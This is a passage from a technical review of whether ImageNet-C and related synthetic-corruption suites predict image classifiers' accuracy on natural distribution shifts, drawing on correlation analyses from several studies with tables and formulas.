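All four training methods help more on the eight overlapping corruptions than on the other seven. With ANT, the gains are 21 points on the overlapping corruptions and 5 points on the others.

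The last two columns show corruptions that the researchers chose because they have zero overlap with everything in ImageNet-C. "Border" paints the edge of the picture a uniform shade, and "obstruction" covers a randomly placed square. DeepAugment does best on ImageNet-C and worst on both of these. Of the ten possible pairs of models, eight are in opposite orders on ImageNet-C and the border test, which gives a Kendall's coefficient of −0.6. This is close to a worst case because of how the corruptions were chosen, and five models is a very small sample. But anything that partly hides an object produces a similar corruption, and a model can get much better at ImageNet-C while getting worse at handling this.

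### Sorting 40 corruptions into six categories

If uneven coverage is the problem, a suite with more evenly spread corruptions should predict better. To test this, Laugros and colleagues first grouped similar corruptions. They computed overlapping scores for all pairs of their 40 candidates, again with ResNet-18 on 100 classes, which gave each corruption a list of 40 scores. They then used k-means clustering to group corruptions with similar lists, raising the number of groups until the lists within a group correlated at more than 0.5 on average, which happened at six groups.

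Five of the six categories make visual sense to people: spatial transformations, blurs, lighting changes, fine-grained artefacts such as noise, and colour distortions. The sixth is a mixture of corruptions that overlap much less, and the researchers expect it to split if they added more candidates. The number of categories therefore depends on both the threshold and the starting list.

The grouping held up on 21 ready-made models that had not been used to create it. For each pair of corruptions, the researchers correlated the models' accuracy drops under one with their drops under the other. The correlation averaged 0.67 for pairs from the same category and 0.10 for pairs from different categories.

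The main comparison uses the same 21 models. Six are plain convolutional networks: ResNet-18, ResNet-50, ResNet-152, DenseNet-121, EfficientNet-B0 and a large ResNeXt-101. The other 15 are modified versions of these six, for example ones trained on adversarial examples, distorted images or large amounts of extra data. Eight of the 21 are ResNet-50s.

The researchers built each suite by picking n categories at random and then k corruptions at random from each. They drew 1,000 suites for every setting of n and k. They computed the Pearson correlation between each suite's 21 accuracy drops and the 21 drops on a target test set, then averaged the 1,000 coefficients.

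The number of categories mattered for every target. With six corruptions per suite, the mean correlation over the five targets was 0.668 when the corruptions came from two categories, 0.694 with three categories and 0.716 with six. With twelve corruptions, increasing the number of categories from four to six raised the mean correlation from 0.720 to 0.740. Laugros and colleagues suggest this is because a natural shift changes many things at once, such as background, resolution and viewpoint, so a suite should test many kinds of change.

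There is also a statistical reason to expect an improvement. Averaging over categories cancels out strengths that a model has in only one of them. Suppose the accuracy drops have the same spread for every corruption, and that every corruption is equally related to the target. If corruptions correlate at a within a category and at b between categories, a suite's correlation with the target is proportional to $1/\sqrt{v}$, where

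$$v = \frac{1+(k-1)a+(n-1)kb}{nk}$$

With a = 0.67 and b = 0.10, v is 0.44 for two categories of three corruptions and 0.25 for six categories of one. The correlation should then be a third higher with six categories, but it is only 7% higher, rising from 0.668 to 0.716. One likely reason is that accuracy drops vary more for some corruptions than for others, so a few harsh corruptions can dominate the average however many categories the suite covers.

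Balance between the categories also helped. Among suites of twelve corruptions covering all six categories, the mean correlation fell from 0.740 with two corruptions per category to 0.680 at the most uneven setting, with seven in one category and one in each of the others. Mild imbalance did almost no harm, as the mean was still 0.738 with three corruptions in one category, one in another and two in each of the rest. Suites of 15 and 18 corruptions behaved similarly.

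Suite size had the smallest effect. When all six categories were equally represented, the mean correlation was 0.716 for six corruptions, 0.740 for twelve and 0.748 for eighteen. Eighteen was the maximum for a balanced suite because the smallest category has only three corruptions.

### How ImageNet-C compares

The next table gives the correlations for ImageNet-C, ImageNet-P and the balanced suites. It also includes ImageNet-Syn2Nat, a ready-made suite of 18 corruptions published by Laugros and colleagues. They selected it from the balanced suites because its corruptions overlap least within each category, not because of its results on the five targets. For ImageNet-P, they used its own stability score, which measures how often predictions change between successive frames, instead of an accuracy drop.

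| Target | ImageNet-C (15) | ImageNet-P | Balanced suites of 6 | Balanced suites of 18 | ImageNet-Syn2Nat (18) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | 0.642 | 0.561 | 0.701 | 0.729 | 0.726 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.565 | 0.437 | 0.678 | 0.707 | 0.691 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.857 | 0.920 | 0.751 | 0.785 | 0.794 |
| ObjectNet | 0.807 | 0.823 | 0.757 | 0.796 | 0.814 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.641 | 0.511 | 0.695 | 0.725 | 0.713 |
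| Mean | 0.702 | 0.650 | 0.716 | 0.748 | 0.748 |

The balanced suites best predict the average of the other test sets, followed by ImageNet-C and then ImageNet-P. Even those with only six corruptions predict it slightly better than ImageNet-C, which has 15. This matters to anyone with limited computing time.

The bottom row is a mean of five correlations, whereas someone looking for a proxy usually wants the correlation with the average of the five test sets. The two are closely related. Let $r_j$ be a suite's correlation with target j, $\sigma_j$ the standard deviation of the models' accuracy drops on that target, and $\sigma_A$ the standard deviation of their average drop over all five. Then

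$$\text{correlation with the average} = \frac{\frac{1}{5}\sum_j \sigma_j r_j}{\sigma_A}$$

Since $\sigma_A$ is the same for every suite, it doesn't affect their order. Rescaling the targets to the same spread first would give exactly the order in the bottom row, but with higher correlations. For example, if the five targets correlated with each other at 0.6, ImageNet-C's 0.702 would become 0.85 and the balanced suites' 0.748 would become 0.91.

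ImageNet-V2 probably has little influence on a plain average of percentage points, because most models lose similar amounts of accuracy on it. If the drops on ImageNet-V2 varied a quarter as much as those on the other four sets, the weighted means would be 0.675 for ImageNet-C, 0.603 for ImageNet-P and 0.742 for the balanced suites of 18. ImageNet-C would then fall further behind the balanced suites, because its best result, on ImageNet-V2, would count for little.

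The order reverses on some targets, though. Averaged over ImageNet-V2 and ObjectNet, which contain ordinary photographs of objects, ImageNet-P scores 0.87, ImageNet-C 0.83 and the balanced suites 0.79. Averaged over ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, the same suites score 0.50, 0.62 and 0.72. Laugros and colleagues say that the ImageNet-V2 result needs explaining. Clean accuracy alone may predict ImageNet-V2 accuracy almost perfectly, in which case the suite that follows clean accuracy most closely would look best there. They could have checked this by including clean accuracy among the candidates, but they did not.

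### Is the ranking of suites secure?

The difference between correlations of 0.702 and 0.748 is small in practice. If scores are normally distributed, a suite with a correlation of 0.702 ranks about 75% of model pairs in the same order as the target, and one with a correlation of 0.748 ranks about 77%. The typical error in predicting a model's accuracy drop is 71% with the first suite and 66% with the second, as a share of the error from guessing the average drop for every model.

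The gap is also small compared with the sampling error. With 21 models, the approximate 95% interval is 0.18 to 0.80 for ImageNet-C's correlation with ImageNet-R (0.565), and 0.68 to 0.94 for its correlation with ImageNet-V2 (0.857).

Because all the suites share the same 21 models, overlapping intervals do not settle whether two suites differ. Williams's test, a standard test for correlations that share a variable, is better because it compares the two correlations directly and accounts for how closely the suites agree with each other. ImageNet-Syn2Nat's largest advantage over ImageNet-C is on ImageNet-R, where the correlations are 0.691 and 0.565. This difference would be significant at the 5% level only if accuracy drops on the two suites correlated above about 0.93. The paper does not report that correlation. It reports p-values below 0.05 for every correlation it gives, but these show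 only that each correlation differs from zero.

Drawing 1,000 suites keeps the result from depending on which corruptions one suite happens to contain. But every suite was tested on the same 21 models, and another set of models could favour different suites. Using more categories helped on all five test sets, though these results are not independent confirmations because they also come from the same models.

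The models are also related, so they carry less information than 21 independent ones would. Fifteen are variations on the other six, and all 21 are convolutional networks from 2021 or earlier. Their clean accuracy ranges from about 70% for the standard ResNet-18 to over 80% for the ResNeXt-101s trained on extra data. Laugros and colleagues write that accuracy drops are comparable only between models with similar clean accuracy, and that their experiments satisfy this condition, but the second claim is hard to reconcile with this range. Since every drop is calculated from the model's clean accuracy, part of each correlation may come from that shared term. In the extreme case where clean accuracy and accuracy on two shifted sets are all uncorrelated and equally variable, the two drops still correlate at 0.5.

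ImageNet-C's mean may also be lower because the developers of three methods in the pool, AugMix, ANT and DeepAugment, had used it to judge their methods. If this made those models unusually good at ImageNet-C, any suite the developers had not used would have an advantage, whether or not its mix of corruptions was balanced.

The comparisons among generated suites are more trustworthy than the comparison with ImageNet-C, because no developer had tuned a model to the generated suites. In those comparisons, broader and more balanced suites predict consistently but modestly better. A balanced suite is probably better than ImageNet-C at predicting accuracy drops on drawings and on the hard photographs of ImageNet-A, but probably no better on ordinary photographs. This is a reason to choose a balanced suite when no scores are available yet, but a weaker reason to switch when the models being compared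 already have ImageNet-C scores.

### A comparison with 326 models

A far larger pool is available for a related question. Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, scored 326 publicly available models on nine qualities, including corruption robustness and what they call out-of-domain robustness. If A is a model's clean accuracy, $A_{\text{corr}}$ its mean accuracy over ImageNet-C's corruptions and severities, and $A_j$ its accuracy on test set j, their definitions are

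$$\text{corruption robustness} = \frac{A_{\text{corr}}}{A}, \qquad \text{out-of-domain robustness} = \left(\prod_{j=1}^{5}\frac{A_j}{A}\right)^{1/5}$$

The five test sets in the second formula are ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch, Stylized ImageNet, Edge (objects reduced to outlines), and Silhouette (objects reduced to filled shapes). The formula uses a geometric mean, the fifth root of the product of the ratios, so that test sets with large values do not dominate.

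The second score excludes ImageNet-C, so comparing the two scores is close to a leave-one-out test. But the comparison covers a narrow range of targets. All five sets change or remove colour and texture, and ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet are missing. Both scores are also divided by the same clean accuracy, which can make them rise and fall together. Because ImageNet-R has only 200 of the 1,000 classes, the ratios do not measure only the accuracy a model loses under shift, and they can exceed 1.

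Hesse and colleagues computed Spearman's coefficient for every pair of qualities and concluded that most of them, apart from calibration and the number of parameters, improve together. This suggests a positive relation between corruption robustness and out-of-domain robustness across the whole pool of models. The relation can be loose, however, as shown by the eleven models with full results in the paper's discussion of the best and most popular models.

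| Model | Clean accuracy | Corruption robustness | Out-of-domain robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVA02-B/14 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| SwinV2-B | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| ConvNeXtV2-B | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| DINOv2-B | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Hiera-B-Plus | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| EfficientNet-B6 | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Hiera-B | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| CLIP-L/14 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 1.04 |
| ViT-B/16, masked pretraining | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
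| ViT-B/16 | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

Pearson's correlation between the last two columns is 0.75. It rises to 0.90 without CLIP, a vision-language model trained on captioned images that classifies a picture by matching it to a class name. Among the eight models with a corruption robustness of at least 0.76, the correlation is −0.23, so ImageNet-C does not usefully predict performance on the other five test sets for the strongest models in this small selection. Hesse and colleagues did not choose the eleven models to represent the full pool of 326, so these correlations are not estimates for the whole pool.

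Hiera-B, a transformer pretrained without labels, has the same corruption robustness as CLIP, 0.76. Multiplying robustness by clean accuracy gives an average accuracy on ImageNet-C of about 58% for CLIP and 65% for Hiera-B. On the five other sets, the averages are about 79% for CLIP and 65% for Hiera-B. Someone choosing by ImageNet-C accuracy would pick Hiera-B and lose 14 points of accuracy on drawings, outlines and stylized pictures.

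CLIP is one of several exceptions. Hesse and colleagues found that vision-language models had lower corruption robustness but much higher out-of-domain robustness than the same image networks trained on labels in the ordinary way. The results were similar for models that learned their features without labels and then had only a final classification layer trained on ImageNet. These models were generally worse than ordinary ones, including on corruptions, but did better on the five out-of-domain sets.

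For other design decisions, the two scores rose or fell together. More training data raised both, as did fine-tuning the whole network after pretraining it without labels. Transformers scored higher on both than convolutional networks of similar size. The newer A1 to A3 training recipes lowered both. ImageNet-C is therefore a reasonable guide to out-of-domain robustness when comparing amounts of training data or these two kinds of network, but a poor one when deciding whether to use a vision-language model.

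With 326 models, sampling error is small, and a coefficient of 0.7 would have a confidence interval from roughly 0.64 to 0.75. The choice of models matters more. Hesse and colleagues found several relations between qualities that contradicted earlier, smaller studies, but they reproduced most of the earlier results when they used pools like the original ones. The earlier studies had therefore measured their pools correctly but generalized too far. Hesse and colleagues also warn that correlations over the full pool need not hold within a subgroup, such as convolutional networks. Laugros and colleagues' ranking of suites rests entirely on convolutional networks, and nobody seems to have repeated it on a broader pool.

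### ImageNet-C as the only test

No published study appears to correlate ImageNet-C, ImageNet-C̄ or ImageNet-3DCC with a leave-one-out average over the full range of test sets. Several papers use more than one of these suites, but for other purposes. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* averages ImageNet-C and ImageNet-C̄ into one robustness score, assuming that they belong together, and keeps drawings and stylized pictures in a separate category. It does not test which suite predicts more. *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (2025) uses ImageNet-C, ImageNet-3DCC and four natural shifts, but it correlates a model's accuracy with scores computed without labels, not with its accuracy on another suite. It remains untested whether ImageNet-3DCC's more plausible, depth-based corruptions make it a better proxy than ImageNet-C.

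No study appears to recommend ImageNet-C as the single robustness test to run. An early version of the ImageNet-C paper, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), describes the benchmark's goal as measuring robustness to "novel forms of corruption", which is much narrower than predicting performance on drawings or unusual viewpoints.

The closest thing to such a recommendation is for segmentation, a different task in which models label every pixel of an image. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) tests segmentation models trained on Cityscapes street scenes. Their mean performance over a suite of synthetic corruptions at medium severity correlated very strongly with their performance on ACDC, which contains real street photographs taken in bad conditions. The paper concludes that researchers need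 not collect such photographs. This supports using artificial bad weather to predict performance in real bad weather on the road. But because ACDC closely resembles the synthetic corruptions, the result gives little reason to expect the same for ImageNet-R or ObjectNet.

Djolonga and colleagues give the only advice meant for people with a limited budget, and it leaves out ImageNet-C. They compared 39 models on 23 robustness measures and found that all the measures ranked the models similarly. They then looked for the two measures that, together with clean accuracy, best identified which of 12 families a model came from. The best pair was accuracy on ObjectNet and on the YouTube-BB video frames, although other pairs were within the margin of error. This result is not direct evidence against ImageNet-C as a proxy, because identifying a model's family is a different goal from predicting its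 average accuracy on other test sets.

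## Does ImageNet-C say anything that clean accuracy does not?

ImageNet-C adds very little to what clean accuracy already predicts about performance on new photographs of ordinary objects. It adds more for video frames, and the evidence conflicts for drawings and other changes of style. Clean accuracy is the obvious alternative proxy because almost everyone already measures it, and it requires only 50,000 images, compared with 3.75 million for ImageNet-C.

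### Effective robustness in 204 models

In the largest direct comparison, Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. The conditions included seven natural shifts and 20 kinds of corruption, most of them in two versions. The models ranged from AlexNet to networks pretrained on a billion Instagram pictures. Seventy-eight of the models were standard, and most of the others had either special robustness training or extra training data.

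For the standard models, clean accuracy predicted accuracy on the natural shifts very well. The straight-line fits had an r² of 1.00 on ImageNet-V2, 0.95 on ObjectNet and on the ImageNet-Vid-Robust anchor frames, and 0.83 on the YTBB-Robust anchor frames. On ImageNet-V2, a second test can therefore improve the prediction only for models that depart from the line. For this reason, Taori and colleagues computed the effective robustness (accuracy beyond what clean accuracy predicts) of the 120 or so non-standard models on the corruptions and on each natural test set. They then correlated the values on the corruptions with those on each natural test set.

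| Natural test set | Correlation with effective robustness on corruptions | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.24 | 0.06 to 0.40 |
| ObjectNet | −0.01 | −0.19 to 0.17 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust, anchor frames | 0.61 | 0.48 to 0.71 |
| YTBB-Robust, anchor frames | 0.52 | 0.38 to 0.64 |
| ImageNet-A | None observed | – |

The intervals treat the 120 models as independent, but many are related, so the real uncertainty is larger. A second table in the same paper gives slightly different values (0.25, 0.06, 0.60, 0.50, and 0.02 for ImageNet-A), which lead to the same conclusions. Robustness to corruptions accounts for about 6% of the variation in effective robustness on ImageNet-V2, none of it on ObjectNet, and 37% on the ImageNet-Vid-Robust frames. Taori and colleagues call the two video correlations significant but not very strong, and leave explaining them to future work.

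Sampling error alone does not explain the low correlation on ImageNet-V2. Effective robustness there has a standard deviation of about 0.7 points among the non-standard models, and the sampling error of one accuracy on 10,000 images is about half a point. Correcting for an error of that size would raise the correlation only from 0.24 to about 0.35. The relevant error is also smaller than that, because all the models classify the same images and so share much of the sampling error.

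The table below shows how much the two kinds of robustness can differ in a single model. Its corruption column is an average over all the corruptions in the study, so it is not exactly an ImageNet-C score.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on corruptions | Effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1 | 41.6 | −0.77 |
| ResNet-50 with AugMix | 77.5 | 50.8 | −0.53 |
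| ResNet-50 with DeepAugment | 76.7 | 53.9 | +0.73 |
| ResNet-50 with DeepAugment and AugMix | 75.8 | 58.3 | −0.08 |
| ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 classes | 76.2 | 47.3 | +2.09 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 79.3 | 49.7 | −0.34 |
| ResNeXt-101 with DeepAugment and AugMix | 79.9 | 65.6 | +0.25 |
| ResNeXt-101 pretrained on Instagram pictures | 82.7 | 60.8 | +1.59 |

DeepAugment and AugMix together raise ResNet-50's accuracy on corruptions by 16.7 points, but they raise its effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 by only 0.7 points. The ResNet-152 has nearly the same clean accuracy as this augmented ResNet-50. It does 11 points worse on corruptions, but its effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 is 2.2 points higher. Training on larger and more varied data was the only method that helped on several natural shifts, and it did not always help. A ResNet-101 trained on 300 million of Google's images had an effective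 robustness of −0.23.

Results may differ on drawings and paintings, such as those in ImageNet-R, which Taori and colleagues did not include in the correlations above. On ImageNet-R, the combination of DeepAugment and AugMix had an effective robustness of 11.2 points, and one adversarially trained model reached 22.7, both without extra training data.

### The bend in ImageNet-A

Accuracy on ImageNet-A stays near chance for models up to ResNet-50's clean accuracy, then climbs steeply. This is because Hendrycks and colleagues removed every candidate photograph that ResNet-50 classified correctly. If photographs differed only in difficulty, and each model classified every photograph correctly up to some level of difficulty, every model weaker than ResNet-50 would score zero on those that remained. If ResNet-50 classified 90% of the candidates correctly, a model that classified 91% correctly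 would score 10% on ImageNet-A, so a one-point gain in ordinary accuracy would become a ten-point gain. Real models don't agree completely on which photographs are hard, but they agree enough to produce this pattern.

A single line through such a plot would run above the models near the bend and below those at either end. The models near ResNet-50's accuracy would seem fragile and the others robust, purely because of the filter. Taori and colleagues instead fitted one line on each side of the bend, and found no correlation with robustness to corruptions. This is weaker evidence against ImageNet-C than the result on ObjectNet, because roughly half of the 204 models are less accurate than ResNet-50, and those all score so close to chance on ImageNet-A that there are hardly any differences to predict.

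### Single corruptions

An average over many corruptions could hide a few that predict well, so Taori and colleagues repeated the calculation for each corruption. The table shows some of their correlations for the published ImageNet-C files.

| Corruption | ImageNet-V2 | ObjectNet | ImageNet-Vid anchors | YTBB anchors | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.16 |
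| Saturation | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.48 | 0.13 |
| Fog | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.04 | −0.03 | 0.04 |
| JPEG compression | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.03 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.07 |
| Average of all corruptions | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.02 |

Brightness alone predicts effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 and ObjectNet much better than the average of all corruptions does. Noise and JPEG compression barely predict it. Two of the better predictors, saturation and Gaussian blur, are held-out corruptions that the usual ImageNet-C score leaves out, while noise makes up a fifth of that score. But no corruption predicts effective robustness well on every natural test set, and none has a correlation above 0.16 with it on ImageNet-A.

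The high correlations for brightness and saturation are probably somewhat too high, because picking the highest of about 40 favors those that are high partly by luck. They also depend on how the corruption is applied. When Taori and colleagues computed the brightness change in memory instead of using the published files, its correlation fell from 0.56 to 0.34 on ImageNet-V2 and from 0.48 to 0.11 on ObjectNet. The published files are compressed. They are also cropped to 224 by 224 pixels, so models designed for larger images get less detail from them. Part of the correlation may therefore reflect how well models handle these files rather than how well they handle brightness. Averaging over severities can also hide differences. *CNS-Bench* (2025) applied ImageNet-C's contrast change at seven strengths and found that the ranking of models can change between strengths.

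A corruption that predicts well is not necessarily worth training on. In Taori and colleagues' results, a ResNet-50 with ordinary training had an effective robustness of −0.36 on ImageNet-V2. Training on brightness changes raised this to −0.28 and training on saturation raised it to −0.27, but each lowered clean accuracy by about a point. Training on defocus blur, another fairly good predictor, raised effective robustness to +1.3, but clean accuracy fell to 31.9%. Taori and colleagues conclude that the correlations are not causal.

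A third factor, the variety of the training data, probably improves both scores. A network trained on a billion varied photographs has had examples of many kinds of lighting and scene, so it may do better on both brightness changes and ObjectNet. Artificially brightened copies of the usual ImageNet photographs add variety only in lighting. Training on a corruption can also help where the correlation is weak. Training on JPEG compression raised ResNet-50's accuracy on the YTBB-Robust anchor frames by 6.3 points, although the correlation there is only 0.40, but such gains did not carry over consistently to the other natural test sets.

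### Evidence from other pools of models

Djolonga and colleagues found that their 23 robustness measures all ranked 39 models similarly. They also tested how much each measure adds to clean accuracy. They trained a simple classifier (a logistic regression) to predict which of 12 families a model came from, first from clean accuracy alone and then with one robustness measure added. Most measures barely improved the predictions. Those based on ImageNet photographs, as ImageNet-C is, helped least, and those based on other photographs or on video helped somewhat more. They caution that a different set of models might give different results.

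They also checked whether the tests have anything in common apart from clean accuracy. For each robustness measure, they fitted a line that predicted it from clean accuracy and kept only what the line did not explain. They then used principal component analysis to look for patterns shared among these residuals, and compared the result with randomly shuffled data. Only one shared pattern was stronger than expected by chance. A test that followed this pattern would predict the others better than clean accuracy alone. But several of the model families had extra training data, and the pattern may mostly reflect that. If so, someone who knows how the models were trained could guess much of it without running any test.

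In the same paper, Djolonga and colleagues compared the 39 models' average robustness with their performance after fine-tuning on 19 other tasks. The correlation was 0.73, but it fell to 0.12 when they subtracted clean accuracy from average robustness.

In *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned nine network designs pretrained on ImageNet, producing more than 31,000 networks, and tested these on 172 pairs of clean and shifted test sets. In some pairs, the training pictures were sketches or clip art and the shifted ones were photographs. They also applied 17 ImageNet-C corruptions, at five severities, to every clean test set.

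Wenzel and colleagues calculated rank correlations within each pair and averaged them so that every task counted equally. Clean error was the best predictor of error under shift among the measures that need no shifted data. Error on corrupted images was also strongly correlated with error under shift. To test whether corruptions added anything, they fitted a line predicting shifted accuracy from clean accuracy, then correlated each measure with the variation the line did not explain. Corruption error lost much of its predictive value. Error on a different, naturally shifted data set retained more and was the best predictor overall.

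A factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying quantities behind many measurements, supported this. Error on corrupted images depended on almost the same factor as clean error, while measures on naturally shifted data shared a separate factor that was hardly related to corruption error. The main exception was that corruptions were more informative about models trained on artificial images and tested on real ones than about models trained on real images and tested on artificial ones.

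The adjustment by Wenzel and colleagues lowers the score for corruptions more than it may seem, because it removes clean accuracy from the target but not from the measure used to predict it. If corruption error correlates at r with clean error, its adjusted score cannot rise much above √(1 − r²). At r = 0.9 this ceiling is 0.44, even if the corrupted images reveal everything about the shift that the clean images miss. Error on a naturally shifted test set usually correlates less strongly with clean error, so its ceiling is higher. Taori and colleagues removed the effect of clean accuracy from both the target and the predictor, so this ceiling does not explain their low correlations. Wenzel and colleagues also tested fine-tuned networks on other tasks, so their study is indirect evidence about choosing an ImageNet classifier.

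### Why raw scores and accuracy drops still agree

None of this conflicts with the high correlations that other studies report between raw scores. Let x be a model's accuracy on ImageNet-C, y its accuracy on another shifted test set and a its clean accuracy. Then

$$r_{xy} = r_{xa}\,r_{ya} + r_{xy\cdot a}\sqrt{(1-r_{xa}^2)(1-r_{ya}^2)}$$

where $r_{xy\cdot a}$ is the partial correlation, the correlation that remains between x and y after removing what a straight-line fit on clean accuracy explains in each. The correlations between effective robustness scores play roughly this role.

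Miller and colleagues' fit implies that $r_{ya}$ is about 0.998 for ImageNet-V2. If ImageNet-C correlates with clean accuracy at 0.9, a partial correlation of 0.24 gives a raw correlation of 0.90, and even partial correlations of −1 and +1 give 0.87 and 0.93. So a high raw correlation between ImageNet-C and ImageNet-V2 is almost no evidence that ImageNet-C measures anything useful beyond clean accuracy.

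Accuracy drops have a similar problem. If ρ_j(f) is model f's effective robustness on test set j and β_j its expected accuracy there, then

$$\text{drop}_j(f) = \big[\text{acc}_1(f) - \beta_j(\text{acc}_1(f))\big] - \rho_j(f)$$

The part in square brackets depends only on clean accuracy, and it usually shrinks as models improve, on both corruptions and natural shifts. Among Taori and colleagues' standard models, the drop on corruptions is 34.8 points for ResNet-18 and 29.6 for the more accurate ResNeXt-101. The drops on corruptions and on natural shifts can therefore be correlated across models even if the effective robustness scores are unrelated.

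This helps explain why Laugros and colleagues found a correlation of 0.81 between drops on ImageNet-C and drops on ObjectNet, while Taori and colleagues found −0.01 between effective robustness scores. The choice of models may also contribute. Laugros and colleagues used 21 convolutional networks, including standard ones, while Taori and colleagues used about 120 non-standard models, many of them trained against adversarial attacks or on single corruptions.

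### Should one adjust for clean accuracy?

Someone choosing a model to use has good reason to compare total accuracy rather than effective robustness, which measures accuracy relative to a trend line's prediction. In Taori and colleagues' results, a ResNet-18 trained with the help of Instagram pictures has an effective robustness of +1.74 on ImageNet-V2, and an EfficientNet-B7 has only +0.11. But their clean accuracies are 73.3% and 84.7%, so the EfficientNet still gets roughly ten points more of the ImageNet-V2 photographs right. The difference is more extreme in the video tests. When a model had to be right on every similar frame in ImageNet-Vid-Robust, adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, yet the ResNet-50s among them were on average 8.5 points less accurate than the ordinary ResNet-50.

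Wenzel and colleagues advise practitioners who want accuracy under shift to focus on improving clean accuracy, and researchers comparing robustness methods to adjust for differences in clean accuracy.

But an interest in total accuracy does not make ImageNet-C more useful, because anyone running it will normally have clean accuracy already. Its value depends on how much it improves a prediction based on clean accuracy. If the partial correlation is p, adding ImageNet-C multiplies the typical prediction error by √(1 − p²). If we treat Taori and colleagues' correlations as partial correlations, the error would fall by about 3% on ImageNet-V2, by nothing on ObjectNet, by 21% on the ImageNet-Vid-Robust anchor frames and by 15% on the YTBB-Robust ones. These figures are for unusual models. For standard models on ImageNet-V2, clean accuracy leaves hardly any error to reduce. ImageNet-C is more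 useful to someone whose camera produces noisy or blurred pictures, since accuracy on those corruptions is then part of the goal.

A more serious objection is that the adjustment depends on which test set is treated as clean. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, compared models trained on ImageNet with CLIP models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs. When they adjusted for accuracy on ImageNet, the YFCC models seemed more robust on ImageNet-V2. When they adjusted for accuracy on a test set drawn from YFCC, the ImageNet models seemed more robust. In both cases, the models that seemed more robust had low clean accuracy because the clean test set came from the other group's training data, so the trend line predicted too low an accuracy for them on the shifted test set.

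Their solution is to adjust for both accuracies at once:

$$\text{logit}(\beta(x, y)) = w_x\,\text{logit}(x) + w_y\,\text{logit}(y) + b$$

Here x and y are a model's accuracies on the two clean test sets, and the weights and the constant b come from a least-squares fit. Using both accuracies instead of one improved the fit most in a pool of 107 models trained on ImageNet, on LAION (captioned pictures from the web) or on mixtures of the two. ImageNet accuracy alone explained 22% of the variation on ImageNet-R and 28% on ImageNet-Sketch, while both accuracies together explained 98% and 94%. Using both also reduced the LAION models' average effective robustness over four natural test sets from 5.96 points to zero.

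Shi and colleagues also tested their fit on models they had not used to make it, which matters because a second predictor always improves a fit somewhat. For ready-made CLIP models trained on LAION, the average prediction error fell from 22.6 points to 2.6, though these models still did 7.5 points better on ImageNet-R than the two accuracies predicted. The method also requires knowing what each model was trained on, which companies often keep private. With very large training sets, it is unclear whether drawings or unusual viewpoints are still a shift.

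This weakens one part of the case against ImageNet-C. About 30 of Taori and colleagues' models were trained on extra data, including most of the accurate models with high effective robustness. If ImageNet accuracy is the wrong baseline for these models, their effective robustness scores are partly an artefact of that baseline, and so are the correlations based on those scores. Shi and colleagues tested no corruptions, so it is unknown whether a better baseline would raise or lower the correlations. Their results also suggest that a second test set of ordinary photographs may be more useful than a set of corrupted ones when models have different training data.

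### Newer models

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to repeat Taori and colleagues' calculation on newer models. The nearest substitute is the pool of 326 models in which Hesse and colleagues compared corruption robustness with out-of-domain robustness, both as fractions of clean accuracy. The rank correlation between the two is 0.80. Clean accuracy correlates at 0.62 with corruption robustness and at only 0.35 with out-of-domain robustness. From these three figures one can work out the partial correlation:

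$$\frac{0.80 - 0.62 \times 0.35}{\sqrt{(1-0.62^2)(1-0.35^2)}} = 0.79$$

In this pool, ImageNet-C predicts a great deal that clean accuracy does not, because controlling for clean accuracy makes almost no difference to the result. This looks like the opposite of what Taori and colleagues found.

Much of the disagreement may come from the choice of test sets. Hesse and colleagues' out-of-domain score leaves out ImageNet-V2 and ObjectNet, so the high correlation is not evidence against the low correlations on ordinary photographs. It is consistent with the large effect of DeepAugment and AugMix on ImageNet-R, which contains drawings and other changes of style. Dividing by clean accuracy also adjusts for it more crudely than effective robustness does, because an ordinary model's ratio still changes with its clean accuracy. The partial correlation corrects for some of this, but not necessarily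 all.

The model pool is a further reason for caution. It includes 57 models made by training 19 networks with each of the A1, A2 and A3 recipes. Their clean accuracy is normal, at 78% to 80% on average, but their corruption robustness averages only 0.04 to 0.06, which means they classify about one corrupted image in 20 correctly. The same networks with standard training average 0.50. Out-of-domain robustness is also lower, at about 0.3 compared with 0.52. Hesse and colleagues suggest that these recipes make models fit the training distribution too closely. A drop this large is surprising and should be checked independently.

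A group like this can produce much of a high correlation by itself. If a fraction q of the models takes the lowest places on both scores, and the two scores are unrelated among the others, Spearman's coefficient is about 3q(1 − q). For 57 models out of 326, this gives 0.43. For the overall coefficient to reach 0.80, the correlation among the remaining models would have to be about 0.65, which is less impressive but still substantial. The group's clean accuracy is ordinary and so cannot explain its low scores, which means that the partial correlation controlling for clean accuracy is inflated as well.

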